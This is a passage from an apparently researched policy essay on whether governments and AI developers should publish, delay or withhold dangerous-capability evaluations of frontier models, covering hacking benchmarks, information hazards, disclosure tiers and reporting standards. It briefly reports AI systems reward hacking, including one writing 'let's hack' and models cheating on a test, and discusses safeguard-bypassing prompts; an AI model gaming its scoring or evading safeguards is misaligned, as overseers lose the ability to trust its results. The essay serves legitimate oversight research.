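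The joint assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 with UK AISI came six days later. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, the test of turning known flaws into working attacks, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The American models reached the most serious outcome, running any code they chose on the target, in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 reached it in none. NIST reports that on The Last Ones, the simulated company network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average and the best American models got to step 28.5.

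For these figures, the testers switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, which are on in the public versions, but tested Kimi K3 with its own safeguards in place. An ordinary criminal might therefore find the gap between the models smaller than the scores suggest. The report was also preliminary, and its estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability came from a single benchmark.

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. The two institutes concluded from this that Kimi K3 could attack weakly defended company systems on its own once it had access, as AISI had concluded about Claude Mythos Preview in April. If such a finding were too dangerous to publish, Kimi K3's results should have been among the first to be withheld, because its weights were due for release within four days of the report.

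### Is the rule selective?

CAISI published new assessments of Chinese models but none of American ones. The reason is less certain. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 were Chinese, but they were also open-weight or about to become so. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes the secret review framework as covering models whose code is not public. The government could therefore be following a rule about closed models that happens not to cover these Chinese ones. A CAISI report on an American open-weight model would be good evidence for that explanation.

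The best defence of the exception is that CAISI relies on American developers to voluntarily hand over unreleased models, sometimes without safeguards, and they might stop if the results became public. CAISI needs no such cooperation to test a model that anyone can download. The government had also told CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models, and the centre had been doing so since 2025, so on this view the July reports continued existing work.

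This defence works fairly well for unreleased American models, but not for those already on sale. CAISI could test the public version of a released model without relying on anything the developer had shared in confidence. UK AISI also depends on developers' cooperation, yet it still publishes results on named American models. The Action Plan's instruction, as Khanna quotes it, concerned propaganda and censorship, the findings he said had disappeared, so it doesn't explain why CAISI could publish Chinese models' hacking scores but not American ones.

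The Kimi K3 report included results for American models without naming them. The best of them could take full control of a target in about half the tasks, which is arguably the most alarming number in the report. Readers couldn't tell which companies made the models, which a customer or a legislator would want to know. But at least one model's identity was easy to guess. The report mentions an unnamed model that completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, and AISI had published the same result for a newer version of Mythos Preview.

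CAISI had named American models in its GLM-5.2 report the week before, but the ones it matched GLM-5.2 with were five and seven months old. Officials may have been willing to name older models but not the newest. That would be something like an embargo that expires as a model ages, which would be easier to defend than a permanent ban. No official has publicly described such a rule.

### An indefinite policy

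By early December the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" was the administration's preferred term for AI. NIST's news list had added an item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, and guidance on preparing for incidents during AI training and testing. The centre was also seeking comments on draft practices for measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks, with a deadline of 22 February 2027. It was still publishing advice on how to evaluate models, but the list showed no new report on an American model.

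The centre's official mission hadn't narrowed to match. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still describes the centre's job as leading unclassified evaluations of national security risks and assessing both American and foreign systems. However, unclassified results aren't necessarily published, and the mission statement doesn't require the centre to publish them.

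The halt was originally supposed to last while the government implemented the order, and it might have counted as an embargo if that condition had set a real end point. The order's 60-day period ended on 1 August, and the White House announced two days later that the framework was complete, but reports on American models did not resume. Officials could argue that implementation is still going on, since the order tells agencies to "develop and maintain" the classified benchmark, but on that reading the pause could continue indefinitely.

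For the public, the policy is much closer to indefinite withholding than to an embargo. It has no published end date, no criteria for deciding which results are safe to release, and no published procedure for appealing a decision to withhold one. A researcher could file a freedom-of-information request for a particular evaluation, but Protect Democracy waited twelve weeks for an answer to its request about the framework and received none of the text. Government agencies may still see the results, and developers and researchers may see some of them, so the policy can work as staged disclosure for those groups.

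The lack of criteria also means that outsiders can't tell why CAISI publishes nothing about a new American model. The model may have done alarmingly well on a hacking test or shown nothing of interest, or the centre may never have tested it.

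## What harm could a published result do?

White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing without explaining how a report on a model could help an attacker who could already use the model. A report could help in several ways, and a delay works much better against some of them than others. Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. The paper classifies these risks but doesn't measure how common or serious they are.

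Publishing an evaluation adds to the danger only if attackers learn something from it that they wouldn't soon have found out anyway and that makes an attack more likely or more damaging. Attackers can learn a lot by trying a model or reading its developer's advertising, so publication usually does less harm than the capability itself.

### Telling attackers which model to use

A criminal who wants help with hacking has many models to choose from and limited time to try them. A published comparison saves some of that time. The risk comes from publishing the scores and the risk judgement alongside the model's name. For example, Irregular's comparison of GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol reveals no hacking technique, but it could help a criminal decide which model to pay for.

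Publishing which model is better at hacking causes harm only if an attacker can use that model for an attack and couldn't easily have discovered that it was better. Often neither is true. Evaluators may get their highest scores with safeguards switched off, while the public version has them on. Developers also advertise how well their new models write software, which is a reasonable guide to how well they hack.

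Information about weak safeguards may be more useful to an attacker than information about capability. CAISI published this kind of information in July 2026, when it compared how GLM-5.2 and American models handle sensitive biology questions. There is still a good argument for publishing it, because businesses choosing a model need it too.

If only the developer can run the model, a delay of a few weeks gives the developer time to strengthen the safeguards. A delay does much less for an open-weight model, because nobody can add safeguards to copies that people have already downloaded. Open-weight models can also catch up before a long embargo ends. GLM-5.2 roughly matched Opus 4.6's hacking ability within five months, so a 12-month embargo on Opus 4.6's scores would have continued for about seven months after anyone could download a similar model.

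### Drawing attention to a kind of attack

A report can create an attention hazard even when every fact in it is already public. Bostrom argues that there are countless ways to do harm, so an attacker has to search for the most promising ones, and defenders who publicly discuss their greatest vulnerabilities make that search easier.

A real example predates modern AI. On 15 April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaida, wrote to a colleague, Atif, that they had become aware of chemical and biological weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them by repeatedly expressing concerns" about how easy they were to make. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* reports that the two men started a weapons programme the next month, with a budget of only $2,000 to $4,000.

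That evidence is unusually direct, but it concerns years of public warnings, and an evaluation result might have a different effect. The claim that the weapons were easy to make caught al-Zawahiri's interest. A headline that AI makes bioweapons easy to make could interest an attacker in the same way, while the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, in which a model gave novices no clear advantage, might discourage one.

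The attention hazard comes mainly from revealing that a capability was tested and judged risky, so redacting technical details doesn't remove it. A delay doesn't reduce it much either, at least for broad ideas that are already well known. For example, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites research showing that frontier models surpass PhD-level experts in helping to develop virology laboratory protocols. A would-be attacker would learn very little from another result of that kind. A more specific idea, such as an overlooked route to a particular pathogen, could still be new to them. Delaying that result would be useful if someone used the time to close the route, for instance by getting suppliers to check orders for a key material.

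### Teaching others to draw out the capability

A finding can be safe to share even when the method behind it isn't. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a company or country may want to warn others that a new system poses a global risk of criminal misuse, but that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share. An evaluator can often publish the warning and withhold the elicitation techniques and transcripts, which would reveal those methods.

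In the best-known example, OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 described tests by METR, then called ARC Evals, of whether the model could act on its own. Toran Bruce Richards, who created Auto-GPT, an early program that let a language model plan and carry out tasks by itself, said the description had inspired him. ARC Evals disclosed this remark in August 2023 in a note on the risks of its own work. It thought a similar project would probably have appeared soon anyway, partly because the developers of LangChain, a toolkit for such programs, had started earlier and independently.

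Auto-GPT is evidence that a published evaluation can spread a technique, but not that this led to misuse. It also shows a limit of redaction, because Richards was inspired by a description in a system card, not by transcripts or code. Bostrom calls this an idea hazard, where a general idea can be enough for someone with the skill to work out the details.

In its 2023 report on agents built from language models, ARC Evals left out complete transcripts and more detailed accounts of what the agents did well and badly. Its best guess was that publishing this material would have reduced risk overall and that most relevant stakeholders would have approved. But some reviewers of a draft had significant concerns, and there had been little public debate, so the group decided to err on the side of caution.

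ARC Evals promised to share some of the material with AI companies and policymakers. It said it might publish more later if the risk was clearly minimal or if further analysis justified it, but it set no date. The group thus withheld the material from the public indefinitely, even though it believed that doing so was probably a mistake.

A date would have made sense, because elicitation techniques tend to lose their novelty. Running a model in a loop with tools was new to many people in 2023 but routine by 2026, when AISI's tests used a standard agent program that did this. A delay of a year or two would have removed much of the hazard from a general technique like this, but a prompt that still defeats the safeguards of a widely used open-weight model could remain dangerous for longer.

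### Spurring rivals to catch up

Publishing high scores may also encourage other developers to build models that match them. Bostrom notes that merely showing that something can be built, such as a nuclear bomb, can make others more likely to succeed in building it. This is a reason to withhold AI results only if rivals do not already know what is possible, the results would make them move faster, and faster progress would be harmful.

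In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Paul Christiano (2023) argues that the benefits of openness are much larger than this harm. Christiano had helped start ARC Evals and was encouraging it to share more. In his view, developers who underestimate their models take too few precautions, and governments respond mostly to demonstrated dangers. People who build models already have a good sense of what the models can do, so published results mainly inform everyone else.

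Christiano also thinks that acceleration is less harmful than it looks, because progress made today uses up easy improvements that would otherwise come later. He guesses that speeding up AI by one day now, through better agents, would slow it by half a day later. He also guesses that a day is worth about twice as much later, when AI is more powerful and more people are working on its risks. On those numbers, the half day gained later makes up for the day lost now. But he would accept any estimate of the later slowdown from zero to 0.9 days, so the overall effect could range from a loss of one day to a gain of 0.8 days, measured in today's days.

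Christiano's overall "wild guess" is that the good from sharing information about capabilities is five to ten times as large as the harm from acceleration. This estimate depends on other guesses, and he acknowledges that he has not given a complete or convincing argument. He was also writing mainly about AI systems taking over, so his estimate shouldn't be used to settle whether to publish a result that could help a criminal choose a model or exploit a flaw.

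Later events have weakened one of his reasons for being relaxed about agents. In 2023 he thought they might become as useful as humans before any serious "reward hacking", in which an AI system games the way it is scored. In 2025 Song and colleagues cited a system that looked for flaws in how its programming work was scored and wrote "let's hack". In 2026 the Hugging Face break-in helped OpenAI's models cheat on a test. These incidents make it harder to argue that faster progress on agents is harmless, but they are also a further reason to tell people what agents can do.

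The opposing view has gained some evidence since then. *Measuring is not enough anymore*, a 2026 forum post whose author once contributed a task to METR's tests, argues that capability measurements now help investors and AI companies more than the public. In January 2026 two people at Sequoia, a large venture capital firm, cited METR's chart of the length of tasks that AI can complete as the "one exponential curve to bet on". The post compares the chart to Moore's law, a forecast about computer chips that the industry came to treat as a target.

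The Sequoia quotation shows that investors read the chart, but it doesn't show that the chart changed how much they invested. One reply to the post points out that METR published the chart in March 2025, after several of the models in the trend had come out. The chart also measures general ability, which is more useful for predicting profits than a score on a bioweapons test.

Delaying publication does little to keep a result from spurring rivals, who can test the model themselves once it is on sale. Withholding results before release might keep rivals unaware for a few weeks or months, but it would also keep defenders unaware.

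METR has since argued for more openness, with limits. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a METR post from January 2025, called for transparency even about unreleased models, but accepted that transparency sometimes conflicts with security. In an interview with 80,000 Hours that June, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, warned against letting an unlimited gap grow between the models companies have internally and those that anyone has meaningfully overseen. She also didn't want critics to penalise companies for publishing more.

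### Exposing a weakness before someone fixes it

Some results identify a flaw that an attacker could use immediately. The flaw may be in other people's software, like the browser and kernel flaws that GPT-6 Astra found, or in the model's own safeguards, like a prompt that reliably makes it give dangerous biology instructions. An attacker could learn how to use the flaw from the published description of it, and often from the transcripts too.

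Delay is most clearly useful here, if someone can fix the flaw and uses the time to do so. The evaluator can still publish the rest of the result. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies redact sensitive details that aren't central to the findings, or restrict who can read the highest-risk reports.

### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI developers, has tried to turn these concerns into guidelines for biology. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, issued in March 2025, sorts the contents of an evaluation by who should see them. It marks some items as "results-dependent", meaning that the right audience may depend on what the evaluators find.

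| Tier | Who sees it | Items with a fixed tier | Items whose tier may depend on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question, scientific field, general methods, participants' backgrounds, limitations, and the methods and results of public benchmarks | Models tested, sample tasks, method of analysis, main findings |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers | Detailed evaluation methods | Full threat models, detailed interpretation of results, general account of elicitation techniques |
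| 3 | Those responsible for safeguarding the model, such as its developer and, where appropriate, government agencies | Training data, private datasets | Specific model vulnerabilities |

Some tiers depend on the result because the same kind of information can be harmless in one study and dangerous in another. For example, a model's name is normally just useful context. But if evaluators find that the model gives out dangerous information and has inadequate safeguards, publishing its name lets attackers know which model to use.

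The Forum's advice on that case is inconsistent. In its notes on Tier 1, it recommends naming a model that is already publicly available, even at some risk, because outside security experts can then help with the problem. Later it advises against naming the tested model if it has an exploitable vulnerability that could significantly increase biological risk, and makes no exception for public models. An evaluator who found such a vulnerability in an open-weight model could cite the guidelines to justify either naming the model or withholding its name. Naming it is better, because attackers can already test open-weight models and their users need the warning.

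The Forum's experts also disagreed about whether to publish elicitation techniques. Many wanted them to be public, but there wasn't enough agreement to put them in Tier 1. The Forum suggests publishing general facts, such as how many hours the testers spent or that they gave the model tools, and keeping further detail within trusted networks. That seems a sensible compromise, since readers need to know how hard the testers tried before they can interpret a low score.

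Disagreement is sharper over threat models, the step-by-step accounts of how someone could use an AI model to cause harm. The Forum would share full versions only with trusted contacts, and would keep those for the most severe threats mostly private. Stelling and colleagues grade developers' safety frameworks and give credit for publishing threat models with the dangerous details removed. A redacted version could satisfy both, and without one, outsiders can't tell whether a developer's tests are relevant to the danger.

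Only one part of the scheme sets a time limit. The Forum suggests that details of a vulnerability may be shared more widely after a fix, or after a preset period such as 12 months. This wider sharing may not include the public, and elsewhere the Forum advises against publishing such findings until someone has fixed the problem, with no time limit. The 12 months is an example, and the Forum gives no calculation behind it. It could be far too long for a flaw that a developer can fix in a week, and too short for an open-weight model still in use a year later.

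The rest of Tiers 2 and 3 have no release date, so most of what the Forum would withhold from the public could stay hidden indefinitely. The Forum's general rule is to share information more widely only when there is "high confidence" that doing so won't create a hazard. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to publish, and the Forum doesn't require similar confidence that secrecy is safe. The Forum is an industry group whose members also have commercial reasons for secrecy, which it acknowledges in the case of training data.

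### Claims of inability, and what silence reveals

According to the Forum, some experts want more openness when a developer claims that its model *cannot* do something dangerous. The developer may rely on that claim to release the model without extra safeguards, so outsiders should be able to check it. Describing a model's failures also usually helps attackers less than describing its successes. The Forum says researchers may choose to publish little more than the overall risk level if a model crosses a danger threshold.

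There is a strong case for extra scrutiny of claims that a model lacks a capability, because testers can easily get a low score by not trying hard enough. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually don't explain why their results indicate safety, fail to draw out their models' full capabilities, and share too little for outsiders to tell how much the results understate those capabilities.

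The case for keeping findings of danger secret is weaker. These findings can also be wrong, and they can have large consequences, such as a government order to suspend a model. Developers may benefit from exaggerating the danger, since a model that seems dangerously capable also seems worth buying. Outsiders need enough evidence to check these claims too, though they rarely need the most hazardous details.

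Withholding only the alarming results can also reveal which models are dangerous. Suppose evaluators test 20 models and find four of them dangerous. If they publish all 16 reassuring results and withhold the rest, anyone who knows which models were tested can identify the dangerous ones. If they also fail to publish four of the reassuring results, perhaps because they are short of staff, eight models have no published result. Each of those eight has a 50% chance of being dangerous, compared with 20% for a model picked at random from all 20.

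A rule like this reveals the risk judgement but hides the caveats. An attacker learns which model to look at, but a hospital doesn't learn what kind of attack to prepare for. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices someone trying to conceal an idea may infer that the idea is valuable. He gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

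The Forum's version avoids part of this problem because the public would still get the overall risk level. Evaluators could avoid more of it by delaying good and bad results equally, so that no one could infer either from silence before the deadline. CAISI seems to stay silent on all new American models, so its silence doesn't indicate how any one of them did. But a uniform delay also holds back reassuring results that are safe to publish.

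Redactions can reveal information in the same way, because California makes developers describe the nature of what they remove. If a developer removes a biology result from a model report "for public safety" for the first time, readers may guess that the new model did alarmingly well. A more general description would reveal less, but it would also help companies hide results that were merely embarrassing.

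An outside evaluator can help by vouching for what readers can't see. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR states at the start that, except where noted, the report contains no redactions that were important to its conclusions. Readers still have to trust METR, but they don't have to guess whether a missing passage would have reversed the finding.

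### Has a published evaluation ever led to misuse?

There is very little evidence that a published result has caused harm, and no well-documented case links a published dangerous capability evaluation to an attack. Auto-GPT shows that a description of a test can inspire someone to build a new tool, and al-Zawahiri's message shows that public warnings can interest terrorists in a weapon, but in neither case did someone use an AI evaluation to cause harm.

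A more recent case is the unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access on the day Anthropic announced the model's limited release. According to The Next Web, they apparently guessed its web address from the company's usual naming pattern. Fortune (2026) adds that they got in partly because one of them worked for an outside contractor.

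The group may have learned from Anthropic's announcement that this model was worth finding. But the forum existed to gather information about unreleased models, so its members might well have looked for it anyway. Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) says they used the model regularly, though not for cybersecurity. The case is a better argument for securing access to a restricted model than for hiding its test results.

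The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that publication is safe. Attackers rarely explain how they chose their tools, and al-Zawahiri's message became public only because a computer holding al-Qaida's files turned up in Kabul. AI companies could look for better evidence in the records of accounts they ban for misuse. If hackers often switched to a model within days of a high published score, rather than after its release or an advertising campaign, that would be evidence that evaluation results guide their choice.

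## What is lost when results come late?

The harm from delaying a result depends on who would use it and how soon. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) likewise suggests planning AI disclosures around what to publish, for whom, and which decisions it might inform. The table gives rough estimates for five groups, assuming the model is already on sale.

| Who needs the result | 30-day delay | 12-month delay | No publication |
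|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders deciding what to fix first | A month of exposure to a tool they may not know about | The warning comes after several newer models | They find out from attacks |
| Buyers choosing a model | Early customers rely on advertising | A newer model has probably replaced it | All customers rely on advertising |
| Legislators writing rules | Little, unless a vote falls in that month | A year's bills rest on evidence about older models | They may get a private briefing but can't debate it openly |
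| Rival developers setting safeguards | Little | They may release several models with the same weakness | Each has to discover the weakness alone |
| Scientists checking the method | Little, unless an urgent decision rests on the result | A mistake may have influenced a year of decisions | Only insiders can find the mistake |

If the model's release is still a month away, delaying the results by 30 days takes away time that defenders could have spent preparing, although it exposes nobody to attack.

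### Defenders need results within days

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Eight days later, two British ministers warned in *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026) that AI models were becoming able to find software weaknesses and write code to exploit them. According to The Record, the letter cited AISI's evaluation, which had found Mythos "more capable at cyber offence than any model we have previously assessed". Natalie Black of Ofcom, the British communications regulator, then wrote to operators of essential services with links to both the letter and the evaluation.

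A 30-day embargo would not have stopped the ministers from warning businesses, because AISI is part of the government. But until the embargo ended, businesses would have had to take the warning on trust, and they couldn't have read AISI's caveats, such as that its test network had no defenders.

AISI published basic advice with its results: install security updates, control who has access to systems, and keep thorough logs. Careful companies were already doing this, so the evaluation mainly gave the others a reason to hurry, though the letters don't show whether they did.

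Longer delays do more harm because models improve so quickly. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that the length of hacking tasks models can complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the best models can handle tasks about 16% longer after 30 days and nearly six times as long after 12 months. A hospital that read about a model a year late would be preparing for a much weaker attacker than the one it faced. The true rate may be faster, since Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both performed well above the trend.

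Some defenders don't have to wait for publication. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the restricted Mythos model so that they could secure their own software. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, found that recorded high and critical vulnerabilities at 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Part of that rise may come from extra spending on finding vulnerabilities. Organisations in the programme could see for themselves what the model could do, but a small company outside it had only the published results.

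### Buyers and legislators

A business choosing a model wants to compare safeguards before it signs a contract. The AI security company Gray Swan runs the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares 54 models on how often attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeed. By early December 2026, it listed 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both dated mid-November. A 30-day delay would have hidden that difference from the first customers. After a 12-month delay, the figures would be nearly useless to buyers, because OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September and launched its successor in November.

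Legislators usually move more slowly. The Illinois audits, for example, don't start until 2028, so another month without a particular result would hardly have mattered. A 12-month embargo on the Mythos results would matter more, because a legislature meeting in early 2027 would still be working from evidence about earlier models. If nobody ever published the results, legislators might still get a confidential briefing, but they couldn't ask outside experts whether it was right or tell voters why they had acted on it.

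### What rival developers learn

Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that developers learn about each other's safety work mainly from public documents, because sharing details privately with a competitor is socially and legally difficult. Cotra, who works with METR, often talks to researchers at AI companies who read system cards to see how rivals handle problems such as monitoring. She says companies have tried a private programme for sharing evidence and found it very difficult.

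Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, found that many outside researchers who find a flaw either don't report it or tell only one developer, even when other companies' models have the same flaw. They propose a central body to pass reports to everyone affected, which would solve much of the problem without publication.

Missing detail often hinders rivals more than delay does. Cotra finds that public reports rarely describe the practical work in enough detail for another company to copy it. Her main concern is loss of control. To address that risk, developers need to know how a safeguard works, and they learn little about that from a hacking score published on release day. A full account of a monitoring method would still be useful three months later, but after a year a rival might have released several models without using the method.

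### How outsiders find mistakes

OpenAI's April 2025 report on its o3 model included a virology troubleshooting test on which o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59%. OpenAI had used an easier format, in which the model picks one correct answer. The test's maker, SecureBio, recommends asking for every correct answer, and when it tested both models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Because OpenAI had stated its format, outsiders could work out why its results had not shown the improvement.

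*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* describes that case and another from Google. The report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's scores on six chemistry and biology tests only with those of other Gemini models. The paper added scores from human experts, and Gemini beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the others. The comparison is imperfect because the experts took a harder version of one test, but it makes the result look much more serious than Google's chart did.

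Such errors can be large. On one set of Meta's hacking tests, other researchers raised the model's score from 5% to 100% by drawing out more of its ability. The model wasn't dangerous, but Meta's test hadn't shown that.

The o3 results also illustrate the complaint that companies don't explain why their scores indicate safety. OpenAI reported that o3 matched or clearly beat human experts on three biology tests, but judged that the model was still short of its "High" risk level. It didn't say what result would have changed that judgment. Outsiders can't refute this conclusion, but they can at least point out that the evidence doesn't support it, which they couldn't have done if OpenAI had published only the conclusion.

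Outside checks are also useful when a company makes an alarming claim. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 had similar scores on several hacking tests. Epoch AI combined about fifteen sets of published scores and found that Mythos was roughly seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, with an uncertainty range of 3 to 13 months. Some of the confusion arose because testers had used an early version of the model. Tests, including tests by AISI, of the version Anthropic gave its partners showed a larger gap.

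Epoch AI found weaker evidence for Anthropic's other claim, that Mythos was a leap forward at *finding* flaws. In the heavily checked code of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI also had to leave out Mythos's results on Cooling Tower, one of AISI's simulated networks, because AISI had reported how many attempts succeeded but not the average progress. Epoch AI published its analysis about two months after Mythos was announced, and a 12-month embargo on the scores would have delayed it until at least 2027.

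### The STREAM standard

STREAM is a checklist of what a model report should contain if outsiders are to judge its chemical and biological tests. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society to write it. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

- which threat the test is relevant to, and what score would show that the model has or lacks the capability
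- how the testers built and graded the test
- which version of the model they tested, with which safeguards, and how they drew out its abilities
- the scores, with their uncertainty and the number of runs
- how human experts or another comparison group did
- what the developer concluded, what would prove it wrong, and how long staff had to interpret the results before release.

A report earns one point for fully meeting a criterion and half a point for meeting its minimum. A developer can omit a hazardous detail without losing points if an outside body has seen it and vouches for it in the model report. The developer can then publish everything else, which removes much of the security argument for withholding an entire evaluation.

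STREAM assesses how a test is reported and leaves readers to judge the test's quality, so a useless test could get full marks if the developer described it well. None of its 28 criteria covers when the report comes out, which means a developer could satisfy them all a year late.

The 2025 comparison graded three reports, on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three predate STREAM, and the three graders had helped to write STREAM. At least one report fully or partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, but none met the other seven. For example, no report gave a sample question, full details of how the testers drew out the model's abilities, or a specific result that would have disproved its conclusion. A developer could add a sample question and such a result in a few sentences.

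Work published in 2026 suggests that the problem persists. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that system cards often lack details of method, and that companies frequently update their systems without giving outsiders access to reassess them. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that developers had done 68% internally. Outsiders usually have only the developer's account of those evaluations.

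The tests are also becoming less informative. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many biology tasks no longer give evaluators useful information, while recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that may matter more for real risks. An average score could hide those gains, so readers need the results broken down by difficulty. SecureBio now runs a public dashboard covering more than a dozen biology measures and nine companies, where readers can see when a test has stopped distinguishing between models.

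*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) recommends reading evaluations as experiments, by asking what the testers measured and which claims those measurements support. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), which is more about how models behave than what they are capable of, also acknowledges that a safety claim is "only as sound as the eval behind it". A developer that asks the public to accept such a claim should therefore let the public see the evaluation.

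### Testing before and after safeguards

A model that refuses to help with chemical weapons may be unable to help, or it may be able to but prevented by its safeguards. The difference matters if an attacker gets past the safeguards or steals the model. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) therefore argues that companies should test the model both with and without safeguards and report both results.

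To show why, they tested four models on chemistry questions. GPT-4o and o1 were about equally capable, answering 70–75% correctly. But when the researchers rewrote the questions to resemble dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with about half and o1 with only 10–15%. A report on capability alone would have made these two models look equally risky. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused about as often as o1 but scored only 55% on the chemistry, so a report on refusals alone would have made those two look equally safe.

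The figures are only illustrative. The researchers had just 39 dangerous questions and no access to versions of the models without safeguards, so they estimated capability using milder questions that the models rarely refused.

By late 2026 both kinds of result were public for GPT-6.2 Astra, but they covered different dangers. AISI had measured its hacking ability with the cyber safeguards off, while Gray Swan had measured how well its safeguards resisted requests for help with chemical weapons. Neither result shows how well the cyber safeguards work. The European code requires developers to compare risks with and without safeguards, but that comparison goes to the regulator.

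A short delay makes more sense for a weak safeguard, which the developer can strengthen in the meantime, than for a capability score.

### Do companies act on published findings?

Publication would be more valuable if it made companies fix problems. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, released on 18 November 2026, looked for evidence that it does in 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations. The reports were published between March 2023 and August 2026 and contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

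Of these, the researchers classed 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might be a credible safety hazard under developers' own published frameworks. They judged that 179 met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179, or 86%, they found no public response in which the company described a specific and proportionate fix, such as a new safeguard or a limit on access, and explicitly linked it to the finding. Governments did little better. The researchers found some effect on policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

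The 86% figure may include findings that companies acted on. A company that quietly fixed a flaw, or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator, would count as not having responded. Companies have a reason to avoid giving credit, since doing so admits that their own tests missed something.

The study also can't show whether publication works better than private feedback, because its sample contains only published evaluations. An evaluator may have told the company about a finding weeks before publishing it, so even a documented fix might not have resulted from publication. Testing this would require comparing these findings with similar ones that evaluators reported only in private, and the companies hold most of those records.

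The results weaken the claim that publication alone forces companies to act. However, they are a poor argument for secrecy, because the public record allowed the researchers to count the missing responses. If the findings had stayed private, outsiders could not have distinguished a company that fixed everything from one that fixed nothing.

### Could private reporting do the same job?

A developer could immediately give its full results to governments and trusted experts and publish little or nothing. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) makes part of the case for this. Some information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, so the company gives outside evaluators deep access and has them share their evidence and conclusions. METR will still publish the results of its risk assessments, so Anthropic isn't proposing full secrecy.

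Private reporting works best when only a few people can act on the information. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* argues that if a company learns that its model can explain new routes to biological weapons, biosecurity experts and officials must know immediately. That is a strong reason to tell them within hours, but it doesn't require telling everyone else. A private report can also be faster and more complete, because nobody has to redact it.

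Private reporting to a government works badly for results on hacking ability, because the people who need to act include the staff of every hospital and small company. A government could send them all a warning, as the British ministers did, but a warning that reaches every business is effectively public. Withholding the scores behind it then mainly stops recipients from judging how seriously to take it. Private reporting doesn't help buyers either, and it helps rival developers only if the government passes the information on.

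Someone also has to check the trusted experts. Cotra argues that if an evaluator publishes only a verdict, outsiders can't tell a thorough investigation from a friendly one, and companies can choose the friendly evaluator. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that badly designed outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. More than 100 signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) want evaluators to keep full editorial control and to be open about their methods, their findings and the access they had.

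Evaluators can be this open without publishing everything. For its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, METR published an appendix on its methods but withheld its prompts and code. Cotra thinks a careful reader could still interpret the evidence about as well as she could. SecureBio has published reports, separate from the developers' reports, on models it tested before release, including GPT-5.5.

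Bowen and colleagues suggest a compromise for sensitive results. Companies would publicly state whether a model had crossed a danger threshold and give the detailed results to a government AI institute, which would write a public summary. This would preserve much of the value of publication if the institute were competent, prompt and free to publish. AISI has often published its findings within weeks. But an American developer that sent detailed results to CAISI during the halt in the summer of 2026 could not have counted on a public summary.

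## How do poll blackout laws work, and why do countries have them?

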